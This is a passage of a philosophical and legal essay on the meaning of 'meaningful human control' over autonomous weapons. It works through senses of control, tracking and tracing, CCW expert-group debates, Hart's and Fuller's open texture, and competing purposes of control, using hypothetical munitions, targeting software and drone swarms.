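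Another test for ambiguity, suggested by the philosopher Saul Kripke, is whether other languages use separate words for the different senses. In French, *maîtrise* means mastery of a machine, while *contrôle* often means checking it. This doesn't prove that the English word is ambiguous, since Croatian has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, yet "uncle" has one meaning. But the French distinction matters to the diplomats in Geneva, because the CCW is equally authentic in English, French and four other languages.

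"Control" probably has several related senses, which share the idea that what happens depends on what a person wants or decides. The tests don't show that it is ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Speakers also leave out who controls what, and when. Either the range of senses or these omissions can mislead a negotiator.

### Four senses and one munition

The commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars before aircraft arrive. A drone surveyed the desert that morning and found no civilians, though one road crosses the area. The army has tested this type of munition, and the commander and crew have trained with it. In the thirty-first minute, the munition detects a matching signal and destroys the radar.

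In one sense, to control a weapon is to *operate or override it during the attack*. Military writers say that a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs human input to attack, "on the loop" if a human can override it, and "off the loop" if nobody can guide or override it after launch. This kind of control requires a working link, enough information and enough time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that being present is not enough, because someone may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally. The munition is off the loop, so nobody had this kind of control when it hit the radar.

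People can also control a weapon by *limiting its effects beforehand*. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues that this is enough for meaningful human control, even over weapons that are off the loop. Each limit rules out some outcomes: a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour can't attack anything the next day. Limits can also make up for a weapon's poor target recognition. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them, and argues that only the policy loop matters.

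The munition's commander did set such limits, but they depended on information that goes out of date. If the 20-square-kilometre search area is a square, it is about 4.5 kilometres across, and a lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could cross it in nine minutes. The lorry could therefore enter after the launch and leave long before the search ended. The commander had good control over the effects only if such visits were rare or unlikely to bring civilians close to a radar.

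A third kind of control is *judging and authorising the use of force*. Someone considers whether the military aim justifies the expected harm and then gives or refuses permission. US policy uses this idea when it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This kind of control is separate from control over where the weapon goes, because a commander can carefully judge and authorise the launch of a rocket that then veers off course, and an operator can steer a rocket precisely without judging whether its use is justified.

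The munition's commander authorised a search for certain types of radar in a certain area, but never considered the particular radar that the munition hit and may not have known it existed. According to a UN transcript, a delegate to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on autonomous weapons, argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target, regardless of when the weapon engages it. That argument would cover a missile that a crew fires at one known radar, but it doesn't obviously cover a munition whose commander specified only a type and an area.

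Organisations also control weapons through *design, testing and command*. Engineers decide what a weapon can do, testers find out when it fails, and commanders decide who may launch it and where. This kind of control covers a whole type of weapon, so an army could have it even if one crew launched one carelessly. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough for control, even if no human is involved when the weapon attacks. Others, including Peter Asaro, insisted that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

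Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between them. They agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that present procedures are enough. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its range and explosive power, whether it can comply with IHL where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this, but the general may not be able to.

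### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside to help somebody but fail to do so, because the phobia prevents the process from responding to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a larger process made up of people, procedures and machines, and propose two conditions that they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

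The first is *tracking*. The whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must be one that would have acted differently if those facts had been different, so doing the right thing on one occasion isn't enough. For example, it would register children near the target if, and only if, any were there.

An image classifier can give the right answers while tracking the wrong property. One classifier seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

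The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

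The desert munition seems to pass the tracing condition, since the commander understood it and took responsibility for using it. It less clearly passes the tracking condition, because the commander wanted to destroy air-defence radars and spare civilians, but the munition detects only radio signals. If an ambulance had stopped beside the radar, the munition would still have attacked.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can also achieve tracking by changing the surroundings, as when planners build separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. Using the munition in an empty desert might have the same effect. They also accept that we may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond, which brings back the problem of deciding how much is enough.

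Wood objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat doesn't respond to the fact that a colleague coming to a meeting will fall ill in a cold room, but its owner still controls it. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is criminally negligent but still controls the gun. Nothing in international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. These are good objections to a condition that applies only to the machine, but they are weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, in which people are part of the system and can do much of the responding. Still, Wood is right that people can be careless with things they control, and an account of control has to allow for that.

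Veluwenkamp (2022) found that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what leads somebody to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it isn't going to, she has a motivating reason but not a normative one.

Suppose the commander wrongly believes that every radar in the desert is military, and the munition destroys one that belongs to a civilian weather station. The munition has tracked the commander's motivating reasons but not the normative ones, because the station's civilian status was a reason not to attack it. Veluwenkamp argues that the condition must be about normative reasons. Theories of responsibility excuse people who act under manipulation because they fail to respond to the good reasons they have, even though they act on their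 own beliefs and desires.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to mean something else in one of their examples, where a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law. They count the tracking condition as satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. Their definition is careful, but it seems to contain a word with two meanings.

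### Where the verdicts differ

Everybody could know all the facts about the desert munition and still give different answers when asked whether it was under human control.

| Sense of control | Was the munition under control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operating or overriding it during the attack | No | Nobody could reach it after the launch |
| Limiting its effects beforehand | Probably | The commander set the area, time and targets, but the survey was hours old |
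| Judging and authorising the use of force | The mission was; the attack on that radar was not | The commander approved a search and never considered that radar |
| Governing it through design, testing and command | Yes | The army had tested it and trained the crew |
| Tracking and tracing | Tracing yes, tracking doubtful | The commander understood it, but it would have ignored an ambulance |

Adding a data link would change only some of these answers. An operator who could see only a radio signal and had five seconds to cancel would have a little control during the attack. The link would not improve the army's testing, and it would hardly help the operator notice an ambulance.

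### The consultation of 28 May 2025

Governments use these different senses when they negotiate. On 28 May 2025 the GGE held an online consultation on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the expression that its chair was using by then in place of "meaningful human control". Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, summarised the discussion for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

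Several governments separated judgement from control. South Africa connected control with directly operating the weapon, so that humans oversee the whole targeting process. It described judgement as a higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon. Australia also distinguished the two, and said judgement belongs to commanders and others in the chain of command. But its examples of control were measures that determine a weapon's effects, including design, testing and setting parameters.

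South Africa and Australia agreed that control differs from judgement, but they meant different things by control. Nobody controlled the desert munition after its launch according to South Africa's description, whereas the army and the commander may have controlled it quite well according to Australia's.

The UK described judgement as the ability to make a decision or form an objective opinion about what to do. It described control as the means of ensuring human intervention throughout a weapon's life and of controlling its effects in use. Mexico distinguished two kinds of judgement, an abstract one about whether a weapon is unlawful by nature and another about whether to use it in a particular setting. It took control to concern the operation of the weapon and especially its effects, and to include being able to intervene when the situation on the ground changes. Germany separated judgement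 and control less sharply, since it thought human control already includes an element of judgement.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also asked whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects anything. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control was not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before selection and engagement. Russia, which opposed the chair's term, also accepted limits on targets, duration and area as forms of control. The ICRC wanted humans to keep control over a weapon's effects, but did not think this required direct physical control at all times.

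France's position was more demanding than its place in this group suggests. France said that an operator must be able to monitor a weapon's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off when feasible. A munition without a data link would have difficulty meeting the monitoring requirement, even if its commander had carefully chosen a desert as the place to use it.

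Austria held that humans need control in both the development and the engagement phases. It also pointed out that "indirect" doesn't simply mean "earlier", but the chair's question had combined the timing of control with the way people exercise it. An operator who redraws a munition's search area during its flight leaves the choice of target to the weapon, while a crew that picks out a particular radar before launch chooses the target directly.

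Human Rights Watch's *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) made a similar complaint. The organisation, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, found it difficult to answer questions about "direct" and "indirect" control without knowing what the words meant. It accepted that "absolute human control is not required", but said that people should exercise control at the time of attack and "not long before". It reasoned that the person using the weapon has to decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for that specific attack, in surroundings that can change quickly.

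### What naming the senses would cure

Describing the facts without the disputed word can show whether a dispute is only about words. South Africa and Australia could both accept that nobody could stop the desert munition and that its commander chose the area, the duration and the types of target. If they had disagreed only about whether to call this "control", agreeing on those facts would settle the dispute.

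Using two words instead of one makes the dispute between Human Rights Watch and Australia easier to see, but won't settle it. Human Rights Watch thinks somebody must assess proportionality at the time of the specific attack. Australia thinks people can comply with IHL without exercising control while the weapon selects and engages its target. They disagree about what the law requires and about how well a commander can foresee the harm half an hour ahead.

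Other words in the dispute may need the same treatment. "At the time of attack" could refer to the munition's launch or to its final dive, 31 minutes later. Wood notes that "attack" is a technical term in international law and can cover a larger concerted effort as well as a single strike. If the attack starts at launch, the commander exercised control at the time of attack. Roff and Moyes had deliberately left open how far a human could be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it.

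Naming the senses also makes it harder to change the meaning of "control" halfway through an argument. Suppose a campaigner argues that every weapon must be under human control, that nobody controls the munition after launch, and that the munition is therefore unacceptable. A listener may have accepted the first statement while thinking of testing and command, without agreeing that somebody must be able to call the weapon off. An army could shift the meaning in the same way by pointing to its tests and training, saying that its weapons are under human control, and concluding that it has met the campaigner's demand.

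Wood suspects campaigners of doing something like this, and says that requiring direct control over every individual attack would be a "ban in disguise". "Disguise" is a little unfair, since the campaigners have openly called for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. But people who endorse "meaningful human control" may not realise that, on one reading, they are endorsing a ban.

The GGE has already tried to resolve an ambiguity in a different word, "identify", by stating which sense it meant. In September 2025 some delegations wanted to define autonomous weapons as those that can "identify, select and engage" targets. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that they soon turned out to mean different things by "identify". Some meant developing a target profile, which is a description of the kind of thing to attack, while others meant recognising something in the field that matches a profile.

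The difference affects whether the desert munition counts as an autonomous weapon. The munition recognises radars, but people wrote the list of signals, so a definition that required a weapon to develop its own profile would exclude it. The ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many other weapons too. On the last day of the session, the chair put forward the ICRC's wording, which kept "identify" and explained its meaning in a subparagraph. Some delegations welcomed this, while others remained concerned and wanted more discussion. The explanation could prevent a misunderstanding, but governments could still disagree about which weapons the definition should include.

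The drafters would also have to decide which senses of "control" a rule should require. If the rule required all five, it would forbid the desert munition, because nobody could call it off. If any one were enough, the rule would allow almost every weapon that an army had tested properly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) sensibly held that how a text characterises control matters more than which term it uses.

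The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December, lists measures for ensuring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The first combines two of the senses of control by calling for both a responsible chain of command and a human to assess the legal obligations. But the draft introduces the list with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a government that took every measure on it could still not be sure that it had done enough.

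## Open texture: cases that no definition foresaw

Even if the drafters in Geneva named every sense of control they required and set a threshold for each, their definition would still have open texture, because it would account only for weapons they had thought of. A later system might meet every requirement in a way nobody intended, or be so unlike earlier weapons that some requirements made no sense for it.

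### Waismann's cat

Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Thornton (2023) explains in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Waismann was attacking the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. If that theory were right, we could in principle list the observations that would verify "There is a cat next door". Waismann imagined going next door, seeing the cat and patting it until it purred. But if the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we could call it either a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. People have never needed to decide, so the way they use the word "cat" doesn't settle which is correct.

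Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor any non-linguistic fact settles whether the term applies. The term need not have any borderline cases today. Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, although chemists could define it by its spectrum, because they might one day find a substance that passed every test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation.

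Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain that we know how to sharpen a vague word, but with open texture we don't know where the doubt will come from. States could make "meaningful human control" less vague by setting a minimum veto time, for example, but they could not set a minimum for a factor that nobody had noticed.

Many philosophers think "gold" is a bad example of open texture because people use the word for whatever has the same underlying nature as ordinary gold, and scientists can discover whether a strange new substance has it. A more recent paper, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. These objections matter less for "control", since scientists aren't looking for its hidden nature. We could know exactly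 how a new weapon worked and still have to decide whether to say its operator controlled it.

An extreme case of the kind Waismann had in mind would be an implant that detects an officer's decision to fire and launches the weapon half a second before the officer is aware of having decided. Article 36 required "a positive action by a human operator" to start an attack. That wording is clear enough for triggers and buttons, but it doesn't settle whether the officer with the implant has acted.

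### Hart's park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a *core* of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding it.

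In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why no legislature can settle every case in advance. One is *ignorance of fact*, because legislators can't know all the combinations of circumstances that will arise. The other is *indeterminacy of aim*. By banning cars from a park, legislators choose peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists. If they never thought about electric toy cars, they never chose between peace and quiet and the pleasure of the children who drive them. Whoever decides a case about toy cars has to make that choice, and so makes the aim of the rule more definite.

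Hart credited Waismann with the idea of open texture, but they were describing different things. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that Waismann meant experiences we can't yet imagine, whereas any legislator could have imagined Hart's example of roller skates. Bix also thinks that Hart's argument is about policy. On this reading, Hart gave reasons for interpreting rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion, but did not prove from the nature of language that they must have it.

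Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, separates open texture from vagueness by whether the drafters could foresee the hard cases. A law that requires drivers to turn on their lights after dark is vague, because we already know that dusk will cause trouble. Open texture is the possibility of trouble in cases that nobody has foreseen. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used the two terms as synonyms, and partly blames Hart, who wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" without making clear whether they were the same thing.

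The two ideas become more alike as a text gets longer. Bix imagines a drafter who spends hours listing objects that might count as vehicles and writing a clause for each. The cases that could still surprise this drafter would begin to resemble Waismann's. Similarly, if a treaty had many detailed provisions on human control, its drafters would already have dealt with the ordinary borderline cases, comparable to roller skates in the vehicle example, and the cases they had not foreseen would be stranger.

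### Fuller's truck

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller denied that the meaning of words settles even the easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought we can't tell whether the rule forbids this without asking what the rule is for. Noisy cars seem to be banned automatically only because the rule would exclude them whether it was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people out walking.

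Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, yet a judge who considers the law's purpose may want to free the passenger and fine the other man.

Schauer thinks that Fuller identified a real problem but was wrong about language. The truck is a troubling example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the rule applied. Schauer distinguishes Fuller's cases, where the words are clear but the result is silly, from cases where the words don't settle whether the rule applies. In Fuller's cases, officials face a conflict between the rule's words and its purpose. Schauer (2011) argues in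 *On the Open Texture of Law* that legal systems need not let officials choose the purpose over the words. Some allow unforeseen exceptions to their rules, and others do not.

Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to fix its core. But Fuller's method works well only if people agree on the purpose, or if every plausible purpose leads to the same answer, as with noisy cars. Some questions about human control also have the same answer whichever purpose we choose. A person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on is a poor safeguard against mistakes and takes no real responsibility for the killing, so we can conclude that this person lacks meaningful control without deciding whether it matters more to prevent mistakes or to ensure that someone takes responsibility. With a new kind of weapon, these two purposes may support different answers, and an interpreter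 who asks what control is for will then face the dispute over which matters more.

This makes Hart's second cause more serious for a treaty than for a park rule. Hart's legislators had not yet decided what to do about toy cars, whereas governments may already have reached different conclusions about what control is for. A new weapon might then show that they never shared an aim.

### What a 2013 definition took for granted

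Article 36's definition of April 2013 is a good one to test because it was detailed for its time. For each individual attack, it required adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. That November, Article 36's memo for CCW delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), used sensor-fused weapons as its example of the technology. A commander chooses the area for such a weapon shortly before launch. Its sensors then search for something that matches a set description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon attacks the first match.

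The memo pointed out that a tractor or a school bus might also match the target description. It considered two possible sources of human control, the target description and the limits on area and time. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else the weapon might hit.

Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can appear when something that speakers took for granted stops being true, as happened with "mother". The 2013 picture assumed one weapon, one commander, a fixed area and a target description that people wrote beforehand. Each of the following systems lacks at least one of these.

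### Software that recommends targets

A program combines drone video, intercepted calls and records of people's movements, and recommends 40 buildings a day for attack. For each building, an officer reads a summary of the evidence, looks at some pictures and approves or rejects the strike. A pilot then bombs the approved buildings.

A treaty that required human control only over autonomous weapon systems might not apply here, since a person intervenes before every attack. Article 36's wording was broader and covered every individual attack. It also addressed recommendations, because it required information on why an object "has been suggested as a target". The officer has that information, approves each strike by a positive action and is accountable for the result, and so meets the definition on paper.

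However, the program supplied the information as well as the recommendation, selecting which calls to summarise and which pictures to show. If it misidentified a bakery as a command post, the officer may have seen only the evidence that led to the error. The 2013 definition seems to assume that people could check a suggestion against information from another source.

Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* finds broad agreement that a human merely approving what an AI system suggests is not enough. That excludes an officer who approves everything without reading it. It is less clear whether it also excludes a conscientious officer who reads everything but has no source of information other than the system. More time would not settle this case, so it differs from that of an officer who has only half a minute to decide.

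Both of Hart's causes apply. The drafters in 2013 could not have known how much of the evidence would come through the same program that made the recommendation. They also had not had to decide whether their aim was only for a person to make the decision or for that person to make it on independent grounds. Requiring independent evidence could lead to worse decisions, since the officer's other sources may be less reliable than the program.

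The question gets harder if the software plans the whole operation. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the international lawyer Masoud Zamani considers systems that could take over military planning from staff officers. He asks whether meaningful human control would forbid these systems outright or only require safeguards, such as a way to interrupt them, and the phrase supports either reading.

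### Swarms that divide up the work

A commander sends 40 drones to destroy the air-defence launchers in a valley. The drones share what they see and divide the tasks among themselves, so that some search, some jam radars and others strike. The defenders shoot down six, and the remaining 34 take over the lost drones' tasks. Then three launchers drive into a village, and eight drones follow and destroy them there.

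Article 36 allowed one attack to include several targets, but did not allow a weapon to carry out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment. If all the launchers had stayed in open country, we could reasonably call the whole operation one attack, which the commander started with a single order. But the strike in the village may be either part of that attack or a second attack, which the drones started without any human action.

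Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". That helps only if we can tell an attack from an operation. This is easy with a single sensor-fused weapon, since it strikes once. A swarm can split up and regroup, so one attack may become several while under way. The area it covers can also move, although the November memo relied on a small, fixed one. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* urged people to be explicit about the object of control, and mentioned weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as possibilities. A delegate who follows this advice and answers "individual attacks" still has to decide how many attacks a swarm is carrying out.

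Fuller would have us count attacks by asking why the number matters. If control exists so that a commander can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, a strike in the village needs a new judgement and is therefore a new attack, while the launchers in open country might need only one judgement between them. But if control exists so that a human decides on each killing, every launcher with a crew needs its own decision, even in an empty field. The parties therefore have to agree on the purpose of control before they can use it to settle how to count attacks.

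### Missions in ordinary language

A commander tells a group of armed drones, "Stop the lorries supplying the troops on the ridge, and stay well away from the village." The system determines what to look for, searches for two hours and attacks without further approval.

One question in the November memo is how far computer programming can operate as a form of human control. It arguably can in a sensor-fused weapon, because people specified the engine heat that the sensor is set to detect. In this case, however, the commander gave the system only a purpose, and the system itself produced the description of the target.

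The order also has a core and a penumbra. An army lorry full of shells is clearly supplying the troops. A farmer who brings them water on a tractor may or may not be, and the order refers only to lorries. The system has to decide whether to follow the order's wording or its purpose, the issue that Hart and Fuller disagreed about. Hart said that someone must take responsibility for such decisions. Article 36 would hold the people who assess the information and carry out the attack accountable for the outcome, but nobody assessed the information about the tractor.

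On the other hand, commanders have always given orders like this to human subordinates. A lieutenant who received the same order would also have to decide about the tractor, and we wouldn't usually say the commander had therefore lost control of the mission. But the lieutenant is a person who can answer for the decision. We can compare the drones to a programmed weapon or to a subordinate, and we can't tell from the 2013 definition which comparison to use.

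The system could show the commander its interpretation before launch, perhaps as a list of vehicle types and a boundary around the village. This would make the case more like that of the sensor-fused weapon. It would not help with a tractor that the commander had not expected and the system's interpretation did not account for.

All three systems are surprises of Hart's kind, since an imaginative drafter could have described them in 2013. A drafter today can write rules for them that require a source of evidence other than the program, a new approval before a swarm enters an inhabited place, and a target description that the commander has read. These rules would improve the treaty by making it clearer about these three systems, but they would not prepare it for the next unforeseen system.

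### Deciding cases as they arise

Adding detail to a definition can also do harm. Hart warned against fixing the meaning of a general term so firmly that it must apply in the same way to every future case. This gives certainty, but it settles questions "in the dark" that people can reasonably answer only when they arise. Suppose states had agreed in 2013 that humans have meaningful control if and only if a person approves each target. The officer who sees only the program's evidence would have control by definition. A crew defending a town against rockets would lack it if they had no time to approve each interception, however well they had prepared the system.

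According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers facing a new case can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on more than one meaning, or coin new terms, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Letting a word take on several meanings would be bad in a treaty. If some governments counted the swarm's operation as one attack and others counted each strike as a separate attack, they would have turned an unforeseen case into an ambiguity.

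Hart describes several ways that legal systems deal with what legislators can't foresee. A legislature can set a very general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an expert body to make detailed rules for each industry. It can require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what that required in a particular case. Or it can make a simple rule with few exceptions, as with killing, because almost nothing else about the situation matters as much.

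Some campaigners would treat an attack without human control the way the law treats killing. Governments that want control to depend on context are asking for something more like reasonable care. But Hart's account of reasonable care depends on courts to make the standard gradually more specific through their decisions, and a general standard like "safe system" depends on a body with the power to make rules.

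### What the CCW can and cannot do

The CCW allows states to make new law in response to a new technology, sometimes early. Angela Kane, the UN's former disarmament chief, describes it in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* as a framework convention with five protocols, to which states can add more. They can also amend existing protocols, as they did in 1996 with the one on mines. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch (2013) cites as an example of a ban on a weapon that nobody had yet fielded or used.

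Amending a treaty is a slow and clumsy way to decide one doubtful case. States work by consensus in the CCW, so a government that wants to keep its new swarm can block an amendment that would forbid it. Even if the others adopt the amendment, it binds only the states that accept it. The GGE can discuss what a term means and propose text, but it can't give a binding interpretation.

States must review the legality of their own new weapons, and these reviews are the closest thing to a standing procedure for unforeseen cases. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* quotes the duty, which applies even when a state is only studying a weapon. The state must ask whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Zamani would make these reviews central to meaningful human control, with stringent and regular checks and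 safeguards suited to the context before deployment.

But governments often carry out these reviews in private. Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain did not publish its reviews. Bix notes that a doubtful case can become clear when it comes up repeatedly and people reach a consensus about it. If British lawyers decide that the strike in the village was a separate attack and keep their reasons secret, lawyers elsewhere cannot follow or criticise the decision. Publishing even a summary of the reasons would help, although governments would worry about revealing what their weapons can do.

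No court has compulsory jurisdiction over what the CCW's terms mean. The International Court of Justice could hear a dispute about them only if the states involved had consented, and the CCW has no clause giving that consent. But under the general law of treaties, any interpretation the parties later agree on carries weight, as does consistent practice that shows their agreement. Until they agree, two governments can own the same type of swarm, reach opposite conclusions about it and each claim to comply.

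Bix objected that Hart wrote as if the same "we" made a rule, met the unforeseen case and decided it, when in most legal systems one body makes the rules and another applies them. A treaty like the CCW is closer to Hart's picture, since the states that make the rules also apply them. But although states make the rules together, each applies them separately, so when a new case arises, each government can make the rule's aim more definite in whichever way suits its own weapons.

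This strengthens the case for precise wording, despite Hart's warning. Schauer argues that it can be reasonable to accept an occasional bad result from a clear rule, because otherwise officials could change the rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they can do better. That argument is stronger when the official works for the army that has just bought the weapon. A state that objected to the strike in the village could protest and propose an amendment, but the swarm's owner would have a say in whether to adopt it.

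## Disagreement about what human control is for

Governments may also apply "meaningful human control" differently because they disagree about why people should control weapons. Whether this disagreement makes meaningful human control an essentially contested concept, like democracy, depends partly on what the proposed purposes are and whether they conflict.

### Four purposes

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives the person in control three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person helps prevent unlawful attacks. As an "accountability attractor", the person can answer for any harm. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human makes life-and-death decisions. Others think control is valuable only if it leads to better outcomes for civilians.

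Those who want human control in order to *comply with the law* can point out that legal duties fall on people. An article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the US Law of War Manual applies the rules of distinction and proportionality to persons, because an object can't have legal obligations. These rules also require judgements that machines may be unable to make. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Enemark argues that a machine can detect something shaped like a rifle without judging who is carrying it and why. A shepherd and a fighter may carry the same model. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because a civilian's life and a military objective can't be measured in a common unit.

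A second purpose is to have *a person who can answer for harm*. *Locating LAWS* (Williams 2021) quotes the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who found it hard to see how anyone could be accountable without meaningful human control. Enemark adds that the blame must be fair. If an army names a commander in advance as responsible for a weapon that the commander can neither understand nor stop, the commander is only a scapegoat. Fair blame therefore requires real control. A state can pay compensation, however, even if none of its soldiers controlled the weapon.

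The argument from *moral agency and dignity* applies even to lawful attacks on enemy soldiers. Heyns and others hold that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone is an affront to that person's dignity. The attacking side also loses the chance to show mercy. Enemark points out that soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy whom the rules allowed them to kill, which a machine that followed the rules perfectly would never do.

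The argument from *better outcomes* may favour less human control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or frustration and can be more cautious about firing. As Amoroso and Tamburrini note, Arkin also saw "daunting problems" and did not assume that such machines could be built. But if they could, it would be hard to justify requiring a human decision to the civilians whom the machines would have spared. Arkin is right that emotions lead soldiers to commit crimes, though they also lead soldiers to show mercy.

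### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes and cannot be stopped

Suppose an army attacks enemy vehicles on the roads around a city. When soldiers choose the targets, they hit a civilian vehicle by mistake in 6 of every 1,000 attacks. A new weapon that finds and attacks vehicles by itself makes this mistake in 2 of every 1,000. The enemy jams all radio signals, so nobody can override the weapon after launch.

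Somebody who cares only about outcomes has a strong reason to use the weapon, since it avoids four mistaken attacks in every 1,000. That reason could fail if AI increased the overall amount of political violence even while reducing the harm from each incident, a fear that Enemark describes. If the weapon made attacking so easy that the army carried out 4,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the weapon would hit eight civilian vehicles, while soldiers would have hit six in 1,000 attacks.

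A lawyer concerned with compliance would treat the low error rate as good evidence that the weapon can distinguish lorries from tanks. But a commander has to judge the expected harm in a particular place, and an average over all the roads is little help in estimating the harm on the one that passes a school. The lawyer might also worry that nobody could cancel an attack after noticing a mistake. The lawyer could reasonably allow the weapon on some roads and forbid it on others.

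The commander can answer for the decision to launch, but it is less clear who can answer for the two mistakes. Williams discusses "normal accidents", the occasional failures that designers can't remove from complex systems. If the army tested the weapon properly and the commander followed the training, perhaps nobody is at fault. The new weapon would have fewer victims than the soldiers would, but the victims' families might then have nobody to blame.

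The argument from moral agency counts against all 1,000 attacks, including the 998 that hit the right vehicles, because nobody decided to kill those particular people. It would still apply if there were no errors. Requiring soldiers to choose every target, however, would bring back the four extra mistakes. A defender of human decisions could reply that better training might reduce the soldiers' errors too. Enemark complains that supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with "human frailty" and ignore the potential for human improvement. But if the gap remained after the best possible training, the defender would have to accept the extra deaths so that a person could decide on each attack.

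This conflict is real, because even if all four people agreed on the error rates and on who could do what and when, they would still disagree about whether to use the weapon.

### Gallie's champions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about art, democracy, social justice and religion can't be settled by argument, yet are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". People often dismiss endless disputes by saying that the parties are just defending their interests or tastes, or that they have confused two different concepts. Gallie argued that neither explanation fits these disputes.

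Gallie's main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, concentrating on speed, direction or spin, though nobody can bowl with speed alone. There are no points, judges or final match. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to convert everyone else.

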